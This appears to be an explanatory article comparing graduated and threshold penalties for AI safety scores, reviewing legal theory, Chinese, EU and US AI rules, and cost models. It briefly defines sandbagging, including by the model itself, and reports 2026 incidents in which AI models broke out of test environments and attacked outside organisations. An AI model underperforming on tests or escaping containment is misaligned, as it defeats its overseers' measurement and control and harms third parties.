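# Graduated versus threshold sanctions for AI safety measured by degree

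## Safety scores, standards and penalty schedules

Graduated and threshold sanctions are two ways for a regulator to penalise an AI developer whose system does badly on a safety test. A graduated sanction grows with the size of the failure, while a threshold sanction is zero on one side of a line and applies in full on the other. The choice arises because many of the properties that regulators care about in AI systems come in degrees. A language model, for example, resists some share of misuse attempts, which may be 60%, 94% or 99.9%. Lawmakers faced the same choice long ago in speeding and tax law, where most of the theory comes from.

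### The refusal rate

One safety metric is the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refuses, such as requests for instructions for making a nerve agent or for code to attack a hospital's network. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator demands 95%. That figure is the *standard*, the score a developer has to reach. The *shortfall* is how far a score falls below the standard, in the units of the metric. A model at 92% has a shortfall of three percentage points, and a model at 96% has none.

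A model's true score is the share of all the dangerous requests people might make that it would refuse. The harm depends on this score, but nobody can observe it directly, so the regulator bases the penalty on a measured score from a test. If graders count 948 refusals in 1,000 test requests, for example, the measured score is 94.8%, but the true score might be 95.5% or 93%.

### Three schedules

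A *penalty schedule* is the rule that turns a measured score into a sanction. If m is the measured score, the shortfall d is 95 − m when m is below 95 and 0 otherwise.

- A *threshold penalty*, or cliff, is a fixed fine F whenever m is below 95, and nothing at 95 or above.
- A *graduated penalty* is a rate t times the shortfall: t × d.
- A *stepped penalty* rises in several jumps: F₁ for a small shortfall, a larger F₂ for a middling one, F₃ beyond that.

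The three schedules can produce very different fines for the same shortfall. In a hypothetical example, the fixed fine is $10 million and the proportional fine is $2 million per point of shortfall. The stepped fine is $2 million for a shortfall of up to two points, $8 million for more than two and up to ten, and $30 million for more than ten.

| Measured score | Threshold | Graduated | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
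| 96% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 94.9% | $10m | $0.2m | $2m |
| 92% | $10m | $6m | $8m |
| 90% | $10m | $10m | $8m |
| 70% | $10m | $50m | $30m |

The two basic designs impose the same penalty at a shortfall of F/t, which is five points with these numbers. The threshold penalty is harsher for smaller shortfalls, and the graduated one is harsher for larger ones. Stepped penalties are common in practice. Raskolnikov's *Six Degrees of Graduation* describes civil penalties in US tax law of zero, 20%, 30%, 40% or 75% of the unpaid tax, depending on how weak the taxpayer's legal position was.

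### Safety scores and capability scores

The refusal rate is a safety score, meaning that higher is better and a low result brings the penalty. Regulators and developers also use capability scores, which measure how much a model could do if misused, such as the share of steps in a simulated cyberattack that it completes unaided. For these it is high scores that bring the burden, and a developer whose model passes a set level, called the *capability threshold*, has to add safeguards or take on further duties. As with penalties, these duties can all apply at the threshold or increase with the distance above it.

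A developer wants a safety score to look high but a capability score to look low. Deliberate underperformance on a test, by the developer or by the model itself, is called *sandbagging*, and it mostly concerns capability scores.

A developer can honestly improve its refusal rate by making the model refuse more of the dangerous requests, which is what the regulator intended. Capability is different because it is usually what the developer sells. A harsh burden at a capability threshold therefore gives the developer more reason to lower the measured score than to make the model less capable.

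### Smooth and bumpy laws

Legal theory has general terms for the shapes in the table. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) calls the relation between a legal input and a legal output smooth when a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, and bumpy when a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a dramatic one. A flat $100 fine for speeding is very bumpy. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother, and smaller increments would make it smoother still.

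The same rule can often take any of the three forms. Several American states lengthen the sentence of anyone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school, while a seller at 1,001 feet gets no extra time. Kolber finds legislators' usual defence, that the law has to draw a line somewhere, "entirely inadequate", because a legislature could instead add prison time in steps that shrink with distance from the school, or add one day for each foot inside the zone. Under the per-foot rule, a sale at the school gate would add nearly three years and a sale at the edge of the zone almost nothing.

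Whether a penalty is graduated is also separate from how precisely the rule is written. A speed law can set a limit of sixty miles per hour or forbid driving "at an unsafe speed", and either version can carry a flat fine or one that rises with speed. An AI statute that required only "adequate" refusal of dangerous requests could likewise use either kind of penalty.

Kolber bases his case for smoothing on the main theories of punishment. If punishment should match blame, slightly more blame deserves slightly more punishment. If it should prevent harm, a slightly more dangerous offender usually warrants slightly more punishment. A bumpy law rounds these small differences to the nearest available penalty, so some offenders get more or less punishment than these theories support. Kolber allows an exception on the preventive view, because small increases in a sentence may go unnoticed and so deter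 nobody. That worry seems weaker for companies whose lawyers can read a penalty schedule.

Another argument for graduated penalties is that regulators may put the line in the wrong place. Kolber (2021) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that a small error in the line produces a small error in the outcome under a smooth law, but can produce a huge one under a bumpy law. Suppose the right standard for refusals was 94% and the regulator wrote 95%. With the graduated penalty above, no developer overpays by more than $2 million. With the threshold penalty, a developer at 94.5% pays $10 million when it should have paid nothing. However, the threshold error affects only developers between 94% and 95%, whereas the graduated schedule overcharges every developer below 94% by the full $2 million.

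Kolber also identifies four drawbacks of smoothing. Courts find it easier to decide whether someone crossed a line than how far past it they went. Perfect smoothness is sometimes impractical. Fixed penalties may give people clearer notice of the punishment for an offence, and they limit the discretion that allows bias.

A graduated penalty requires more precise fact-finding than a threshold penalty, even though any test that shows a failure on a numerical score also shows its size. A regulator with a threshold penalty who sees 600 refusals in the first 1,000 requests can stop testing. A regulator with a graduated penalty still has to find out whether the true figure is 58% or 62%, because at $2 million a point the difference changes the penalty by $8 million.

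The case for smoothing may be stronger outside criminal law. In *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, Fox and Goldin (2020) weighed efficiency, complexity, administration and tax planning. They concluded that sliding scales are often feasible and often serve the aims of tax policy better than the sharp lines now widespread in tax law.

None of this helps if the penalty is based on the wrong input. Kolber treats the choice of input as prior to the choice of shape, and the refusal rate shows why. A model that refused every request would score 100%, and one that refused everything except the few requests that could kill thousands might score 99%. A smooth fine based on that metric would still penalize the wrong thing.

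### Sanctions that resist scaling

A regulator can set a fine at any amount. It can also refuse a permit, order a model off the market, or add duties such as outside audits and incident reports, but several of these sanctions are all-or-nothing. For example, a developer either has permission to release a model or does not.

Kolber found the same difficulty with prison. The step from no nights in prison to one is far larger than the step from 999 to 1,000, partly because any time in prison hurts a person's chances of work. Sentence length is therefore less continuous than it looks. Withdrawing a product from the market probably has a similar effect. Customers who have to switch to a rival on the first day may not come back on the thirtieth, so even a short suspension starts with a large penalty.

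With some ingenuity, some all-or-nothing sanctions can be graduated. American courts generally give no credit against a sentence for time in home confinement before trial, and Kolber proposes one day of credit for every ten. Similarly, a regulator could suspend a model for one week for each point it falls below the required score, license it for a limited number of users, or audit it more often as its score falls.

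Graduated schedules tend to have minor thresholds at both ends. At the bottom, a shortfall of a tenth of a point may not be worth the expense of pursuing, so the regulator ignores it or sets a minimum fine. At the top, once the fine reaches the statutory maximum, a worse score doesn't increase it.

### A price or a sanction

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, drew a distinction similar to Kolber's but not quite the same. *The Carrot and the Stick*, a 1985 summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, defines a price as money people pay for doing what the law permits and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. A sanction typically applies in full as soon as someone crosses the legal boundary, whereas a price rises gradually with the amount of the activity.

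People respond differently to sanctions and prices. Most sanctions are more than large enough to deter, so a somewhat bigger penalty would change few people's minds. People respond instead to where the line is. Under a price, they weigh benefit against cost at every step, and many adjust when the price changes.

Cooter concluded from this that officials should use sanctions when they know the right level of behaviour but cannot measure the harm in particular cases, and prices when they can measure the harm but do not know the right level. A regulator who could measure the harm to the public from each unrefused request, but did not know whether the standard should be 95% or 97%, would set t equal to the harm per point and let developers choose their own scores. A regulator who knew what a careful developer can achieve, but could not measure the harm, would set the threshold at that level.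 Both are hard to determine for AI misuse, though what careful developers can achieve is probably easier to find out.

The harm is hard to price partly because money cannot make up for some losses. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, contrasts permitted conduct, where the injurer pays damages that fully compensate the victim, with forbidden conduct, where the injurer must pay more than they gained. Compensation makes sense for a wrecked car, but it may be impossible in principle for the death of a child, since no sum would leave the parent indifferent.

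Cooter avoids this problem by working backwards from the care that a community already expects. If social norms require a precaution with burden B, and the precaution lowers the probability of an accident by p, then liability should be L = B/p. A norm of spending $100 to cut the risk of a child's death by 0.0001 implies liability of $1 million. This amount is set to make a self-interested firm take the expected care, not to measure the value of the child. Applying the method to AI would require an accepted level of spending on safeguards and an estimate of how much that spending reduces risk.

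A graduated penalty can be a sanction rather than a price. A speeding fine of $10 per mile per hour over the limit rises like a price, but speeding remains illegal. A regulator who adopts t × d therefore still has to decide whether a developer at 93% may go on selling the model after paying its $4 million. If it may, the fine is a price charged for scores below 95%. If it may not, the fine is a sanction that varies by degree, and the regulator needs some further power to use against a developer that keeps paying and never improves.

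### By degree of what?

"Graduated sanctions" also commonly refers to penalties that increase with repeat offences rather than with the size of the shortfall, such as a warning for the first offence, a fine for the second and the loss of a licence for the third. Raskolnikov, working mainly from US tax law, identifies six dimensions along which sanctions vary, and each has a counterpart on the refusal metric.

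| Dimension | What varies | On the refusal metric |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | How far the conduct departs from what the law permits | The size of the shortfall |
| Magnitude | The amount at stake | The number of dangerous requests the model answers |
| Culpability | The offender's state of mind | Whether the developer knew the model would fail |
| Effort | The care taken to comply | How thoroughly the developer tested before release |
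| Likelihood of detection | How easily the authorities can find the violation | Whether the developer disclosed or hid the result |
| Offence history | The record of earlier violations | Earlier failed tests |

The size of a shortfall is a matter of aggressiveness, which Raskolnikov illustrates with driving at 60 or at 90 in a 55 zone. Magnitude refers to the amount at stake. In tax, a person can flatly evade ten dollars or take a cautious position that saves a million. Similarly, a model that refuses 70% of 1,000 dangerous requests a year answers 300 of them, while one that refuses 94% of ten million answers 600,000. A penalty based on the percentage alone falls harder on the first developer. A regulator who cares about total harm would have to multiply by the number of requests, or use a proxy such as users or revenue.

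The economic rationale for graduated sanctions is much clearer for magnitude than for aggressiveness. The more an offender gains from a violation, the larger the penalty needed to cancel the gain. Raskolnikov finds the theory on aggressiveness thin, and one standard argument even implies lower fines for more flagrant violations. If fines exist to make up for the offenders who get away, flagrant speeders should pay less per offence than marginal ones, because authorities catch them more often. This problem does not arise where a regulator tests every model before release, because no failing developer escapes the test. It remains where the regulator relies on spot checks, since a small sample will reveal a 25-point shortfall but may miss a half-point one.

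Offence history can vary independently of everything else in the table. A regulator might fine every score below 95% the same $10 million the first time, $20 million the second and $30 million the third. The fine then rises with each offence but doesn't depend on how far the score falls below 95%. A developer that scores 94.9% three times in a row pays $60 million in total, while one that scores 60% once pays $10 million. Economists have had great trouble justifying such escalation. Raskolnikov quotes Winand Emons, who has studied the question for years, as saying that escalating penalties may be optimal only "under rather special circumstances". Raskolnikov also notes plausible arguments that penalties for regulatory offences should fall with repetition, and guesses that the reasons for punishing repeat offenders more heavily lie outside economics.

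## What AI rules now do when a safety score falls short

None of the main AI rules in China, the European Union or the United States charges a developer a set amount for each point by which a safety score falls short. China sets numerical pass marks for a model's answers, but the result of missing one is the same however large the shortfall. The EU can fine a developer more for a more serious infringement, but it has no scale for converting a safety score into a fine. California and New York mainly penalise developers for failing to publish or report.

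| Regime | What the rule looks at | Who sets the line | What follows from crossing it | Does the sanction grow with the shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Shares of acceptable answers, refusals and needless refusals | The state | A non-compliant result, which can hold up the service's filing | No |
| EU AI Act | Whether the developer assessed and reduced risks | The law sets the duties, the developer its own risk tiers | Corrective measures, withdrawal from the market or a fine | Only through the Commission's view of gravity |
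| California, SB 53 | Publication, reporting, honesty and adherence to the developer's own plan | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation | By "severity", with no scale |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reporting and honesty | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No, though the maximum rises with repetition |

### China's pass marks

China's market regulator and its standards agency issued GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025, effective 1 November that year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Some of the companies that have to take the test helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

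A model has to reach three numerical marks:

- At least 90% of its answers to at least 1,000 sampled questions must be free of all 31 risks on a list. Human graders check one sample and software checks another, and the model has to reach 90% on both.
- It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should answer.

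With the smallest permitted samples, a model that refuses 285 of the 300 dangerous questions passes and one that refuses 284 fails. A model whose true refusal rate is close to the threshold could therefore pass on one sample and fail on the next.

A model that refuses everything would fail on the third mark. A developer also can't pass by making the model avoid whole topics, because the questions it should answer include delicate subjects, such as China's political system, its history, religion and gender.

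The 90% mark is a cruder measure because an answer containing any of the 31 risks counts as one unacceptable answer, however serious the risk. These risks range from promoting terrorism and inciting subversion of the state to regional discrimination, defamation and leaking trade secrets. Two models that both score 91% could therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do.

The rule for judging the result is a pure threshold. An assessor checks five things: scores for acceptable content and for refusals, suitable internal documents, technical measures for accuracy, and proper labelling of generated images and video. If any one falls short, the model's output is non-compliant, however well the model does on the others. A model with 89.9% acceptable answers gets the same result as one with 40%, and so does a model with perfect scores whose developer labels its images wrongly.

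The standard treats training data the same way. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the developer has to check a sample, and if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. After filtering, the developer has to check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of them have to be acceptable.

### Filing and enforcement in China

Of these numbers, only the 90% mark is a requirement in the main text. The sample sizes, the 95% and 5% marks and the all-or-nothing judgment come from an appendix labelled "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others.

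The "T" in GB/T marks the whole standard as recommended. Chinese law requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, which have the plain prefix GB, but only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. A recommended standard can still matter a great deal if officials use it to make other decisions, as they do here with filings. Under measures China adopted in 2023, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, a company must complete this filing before it can open such a service to the Chinese public. The standard's introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports.

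The standard itself contains no fine and no rule on what happens to a filing after a failed test. The developer would probably have to delay its launch while it fixes the model and tests again, or cancel the launch if it can't fix the model. This may make the sanction somewhat graduated in practice. A developer whose model scored 89% might need a week of further training, while one whose model scored 60% might need months and so lose more sales, even though both failed.

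In a note to its translation, CSET says it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. The note doesn't single out the pass marks, and a percentage is easier to check than whether a developer had permission for every copyrighted work in its training data. But frequent updates are a problem for the pass marks too. After an important update, the developer is supposed to run a new assessment in-house, so the company with a product to release also grades the test. The question banks also need updating at least once a month, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

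### Fines under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no pass mark for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT. Their developers have to document them, and developers of the most advanced ones also have to test them and reduce serious risks. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

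The Commission can impose a fine if the developer, intentionally or through negligence, did any of four things:

- broke the Act's rules for these models;
- failed to answer a request for information, or gave a false or incomplete answer;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested;
- refused to give access to the model for an evaluation.

A poor score is not on the list. It could be evidence that the developer failed to reduce a risk, but the Commission would still have to show that the failure broke a rule.

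The maximum fine depends on the size of the company. It is €15 million for developers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and it rises with turnover above that. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, but the current text of Article 101 sets one maximum for all four grounds, so a developer can be fined as much for ignoring a request for information as for releasing a dangerous model.

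Below the maximum, the fine must be proportionate and depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also consider any commitments the developer made, including under a code of practice. A larger shortfall would probably count as a graver infringement, so the penalty is loosely graduated. But no fixed scale links the fine to a score, so a developer at 92% can't work out what it would save by reaching 93%. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine on review, which makes the final amount harder to predict.

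*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out the procedure and has no formula for fines either. A developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission generally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. The Commission can also do its own measuring. It can demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests.

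The regulation's harshest power is the interim measure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. Keeping a model off the market could easily cost its developer more than a fine. A fine of 3% of a year's turnover equals about eleven days of worldwide sales. A developer with a quarter of its sales in the EU, all from one model, would lose about as much from six weeks off the EU market.

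The Commission is likely to begin with something milder. Christoph describes its powers to request information, evaluate the model, and require changes, up to a recall, as designed to escalate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". A developer can also end a case over a serious risk by offering commitments that the Commission then makes binding. These steps are graduated mostly by how well the developer cooperates, so a developer that quickly agrees to fix a large shortfall may face milder measures than one that has a small shortfall but refuses to hand over documents.

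### Lines that developers draw for themselves

EU rules use measured scores mainly in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the chapter, which covers *systemic risks*, large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control.

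Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, each developer that signs agrees to divide such a risk into measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. For instance, a developer could set its first cyberattack tier at completing 30% of the steps in a simulated attack and its second at 60%. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier would require, so its burden rises in steps as capability grows, much like a stepped penalty.

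Measure 4.2 is a threshold rule. The developer may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by the developer's own criteria. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. Like any burden that applies once a model reaches a certain capability score, this gives the developer a reason to understate what the model can do.

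The chapter requires an "appropriate" safety margin but gives no figure for it. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have drawn out its full ability, and users may find ways around the safeguards. With a margin of ten points, the developer in the example would treat a score of 50% as reaching the 60% tier. Another developer could choose a margin of two points and justify it in its report to the AI Office.

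A limit that a developer sets for itself restrains it less if the developer can easily change it. The Code lets developers update their risk plans if they record what changed and why, and gives them until two weeks before release to confirm the plan. A developer could therefore raise a tier late in the process, although the AI Office would receive the new version and the explanation. CSET's (2025) analysis of the Code seems slightly too strong in arguing that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it beforehand, and so cannot loosen it just before a release.

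The Code has no penalties of its own. If a developer released a model that exceeded the developer's own limit, the Commission would need to establish that the release broke the Act. It could then consider the broken commitment when setting the fine. A bad score therefore first obliges a signatory to stop, and a fine becomes likely only if the signatory goes ahead anyway.

### The first EU investigations

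The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

The cases that have gone furthest began with incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

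The Commission has not fined OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. There is no sign that it has fined any other developer of general-purpose models.

The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In either case, the dispute is about how the companies contained their models. A fine would show how the Commission weighs the gravity of an infringement, but give developers little idea of what a low refusal rate might cost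 them.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. It must describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify a catastrophic risk and the safeguards it applies. The law lets each developer decide where to set those thresholds.

The penalty clause, which Counsel Stack publishes as *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), makes a large developer liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, report a serious incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

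A poor score matters under SB 53 only if the developer has promised a better one. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that refuses fewer than 95% of dangerous requests, and the developer releases one that refuses 92%. The developer has broken its own framework and could owe a penalty, perhaps a larger one than if the model had refused 94.9%. If the framework had required only "strong" refusal, the same release might not have broken it. Developers who commit to precise numbers therefore take on more legal risk than those who stay vague. They can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

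The sums are small for the companies concerned. Large developers under SB 53 have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU maximum is at least fifteen times that share. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Its penalties would have been much larger, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The developer of a model trained with $200 million of computing could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The maximum would have risen with the scale of the model but, again, not with the size of a shortfall.

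Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover the OpenAI hack. The law's definitions help explain why. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A serious intrusion into another company's computers can still fall well short of that. The California Attorney General has since announced a lawsuit, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

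New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers again publish their own approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the state's attorney general can sue large developers for failing to meet their reporting duties or for making false statements. These grounds do not include a low score that the developer reports honestly.

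New York's penalties are graduated by offence history, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before an amendment in March 2026, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

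### Thresholds for coverage

The EU and the American states use exact numbers to decide which developers have duties. China instead uses numbers to decide which services fail its standard. That standard mainly targets services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, a criterion defined in words rather than numbers.

The usual number is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU treats a model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations and presumes that it poses systemic risk above 10^25. California's threshold is 10^26, including the compute used for later fine-tuning. Crossing one of these thresholds is not an offence. In the EU, a developer that goes from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 operations is not fined, but must then evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

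Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It would be a poor basis for punishment because it doesn't measure how a model behaves. A model above the compute threshold may refuse 99.9% of dangerous requests, while one below it refuses almost none.

Compute thresholds also go out of date. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, give developers a quick way to contest it, or consider thresholds based on capability. Capability thresholds would make coverage depend on a test score, which would again give developers an incentive to score low.

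California adds a second threshold based on revenue. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report critical incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and only they face the civil penalty. The law counts affiliated companies' revenue too, so a large developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving its models into a small subsidiary. New York first defined its large developers by compute, then switched to the same $500 million threshold.

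## What each schedule rewards when the score is exact

If a regulator measures every model's refusal rate without error, a developer that cares only about money will choose the score that minimizes its safety costs plus its penalty. Many developers have other motives, and noisy scores change some of the results, but this simple case isolates the effect of the penalty schedule.

### Two decision rules

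Under a threshold penalty, a developer below the standard can sensibly either improve exactly to the standard or do nothing and pay the fine F. Improving only partway would cost money without reducing the fine. The developer therefore complies if closing the whole shortfall costs less than F, and otherwise pays.

Under a graduated penalty, the developer keeps raising its score until the next point would cost more than the rate t or the score reaches the standard.

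The *marginal incentive* is the expected penalty a developer avoids by improving its true score by one point. Under a graduated penalty, it is t for each point up to the standard. Under a threshold penalty, it is F for the point that reaches the standard and zero for all earlier points.

If the regulator doesn't catch every failure, the developer compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example from Indian data protection law, in which compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A sanctioned breach would cost it a fine of 2.5 billion, the legal maximum, and another billion in lost reputation. With a 15% chance of being sanctioned, the expected loss is 525 million, so the company complies. It would comply even if the chance were 3%. The fine in this example is large enough, and compliance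 depends on whether the authority has the resources to detect breaches.

### Two developers ten points short

Two developers each have a model that refuses 85% of dangerous requests, and the standard is 95%. Raising the score by r percentage points costs kr²/2 million dollars, so each point costs more than the one before. Full compliance would cost the low-cost developer (k = 1) $50 million and the high-cost developer (k = 4) $200 million.

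With a fixed fine of $100 million, the low-cost developer spends $50 million to comply. The high-cost developer would have to spend $200 million, so it does nothing and pays the fine.

At a rate of $10 million per point, the low-cost developer also complies fully, because even its last point costs just under $10 million. The high-cost developer stops improving after 2.5 points, when the cost of another point, 4r, reaches $10 million. It spends $12.5 million on improvements, pays $75 million for the 7.5 points it still falls short, and ends up with a model that refuses 87.5%.

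A fixed fine of $250 million makes both developers comply, and the regulator collects nothing.

To compare these outcomes, suppose that each point of shortfall does $10 million of harm to the public, with no harm above 95%. The table adds the developers' safety costs to the harm that remains. It leaves out the fines because they only move money from the developer to the state. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) makes the same assumption about fines.

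| Penalty | Low-cost developer improves by | High-cost developer improves by | Safety costs | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | $200m | $200m |
| Fixed fine of $100m | 10 | 0 | $50m | $100m | $150m |
| Fixed fine of $250m | 10 | 10 | $250m | 0 | $250m |
| $5m per point | 5 | 1.25 | $15.6m | $137.5m | $153.1m |
| $10m per point | 10 | 2.5 | $62.5m | $75m | $137.5m |
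| $20m per point | 10 | 5 | $100m | $50m | $150m |

The $250 million fine achieves perfect compliance but has the highest total cost, even compared with no penalty, because it makes the high-cost developer spend $200 million to prevent $100 million of harm. The $10 million rate has the lowest total cost because each developer stops once another point would cost more than the harm it prevents.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax set below the marginal harm leaves part of the harm unpriced. At $5 million per point, for instance, the low-cost developer stops halfway. But the rate doesn't have to be very accurate here, because halving or doubling it raises the total by less than $16 million.

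The fixed fine of $100 million also does fairly well, because it happens to equal the harm from a ten-point shortfall. A developer ten points short therefore complies only if compliance costs less than the harm. But a flat fine can match the harm at only one size of shortfall. A developer one point short, whose model causes only $10 million of harm, faces the same fine and would spend up to $100 million to avoid it.

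These results depend on the harm being fairly small. The high-cost developer's last point costs about $40 million. If each missing point did at least that much harm, full compliance would be worthwhile for both developers, and a fixed fine of $250 million would produce the same scores as a fine of $40 million per missing point.

A developer can also leave the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. A minimum safety level raises safety spending, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the supplier out. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. If the high-cost developer in the two-developer example earned $150 million before safety costs and penalties, it would withdraw its model under the $250 million fine but stay under the $10 million rate,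 which would cost it $87.5 million in all.

### What the regulator has to know

In this example, the regulator can choose the best rate knowing only the harm per point, but to choose the best pass mark it also needs to know the developers' costs. If both developers have to meet the same mark, the best one is 89%. The regulator would need both values of k to find that mark, and the total would be $160 million, still higher than with the $10 million rate. Separate marks of 95% and 87.5% would do as well as the rate, but the regulator would have to learn each developer's costs, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate them.

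The main argument for charging by harm in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) is that a company usually knows its own costs better than the state does. If the charge equals the harm, the company uses that knowledge to choose the right level of safety. When its costs change, the company adjusts on its own, whereas a regulator would have to revise a fixed limit.

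They also argue, contrary to the common view, that uncertainty about harm is no reason to prefer a fixed limit. If the harm is equally likely to be $5 million or $15 million per point, the regulator should charge $10 million per point. That charge will be too high or too low, but a limit based on the same estimate would also be wrong, and it would make no use of what companies know about their costs.

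This argument is weaker if the score is a poor guide to harm. *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities* (Kang 2024) studies cases in which the state can't tax a harm directly and instead taxes a product that causes different amounts of it. Bans and mandates can then be the best policy. The refusal rate has this problem because it gives every dangerous request the same weight. This strengthens Cooter's case for a sanction set at the score a careful developer can reach.

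### No reward for exceeding the standard

Neither schedule gives a developer any reason to go above 95%, because the penalty there is zero and further safety work only adds costs. Polinsky and Shavell show that if a company pays nothing once it meets a standard of care, and the standard is set at the best level, its cheapest choice is to meet the standard exactly.

A threshold can leave cheap improvements unmade. Suppose a third developer also starts at 85% but has a k of only 0.5. It would reach 95% for $25 million and could reach 100% for another $31 million. If each point above 95% also prevented $10 million of harm, those last five points would be worth $50 million, but the developer would stop at 95%.

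Under a standard, the developer also pays nothing for the harm from the 5% of dangerous requests that its model still answers. Polinsky and Shavell argue that standards therefore lead to too much of the regulated activity. For example, drivers who meet an emissions standard have no reason to consider the pollution from each extra mile. Likewise, a developer that meets the standard has no reason to consider the misuse that comes with each extra user.

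One remedy is to extend the schedule above the line, either by charging the developer for every dangerous request the model answers or by paying the developer for each point above 95%. Both give the same marginal incentive but differ in whether the state or the developer pays. The regulator would also need a penalty for needless refusals, like the 5% mark in China's standard.

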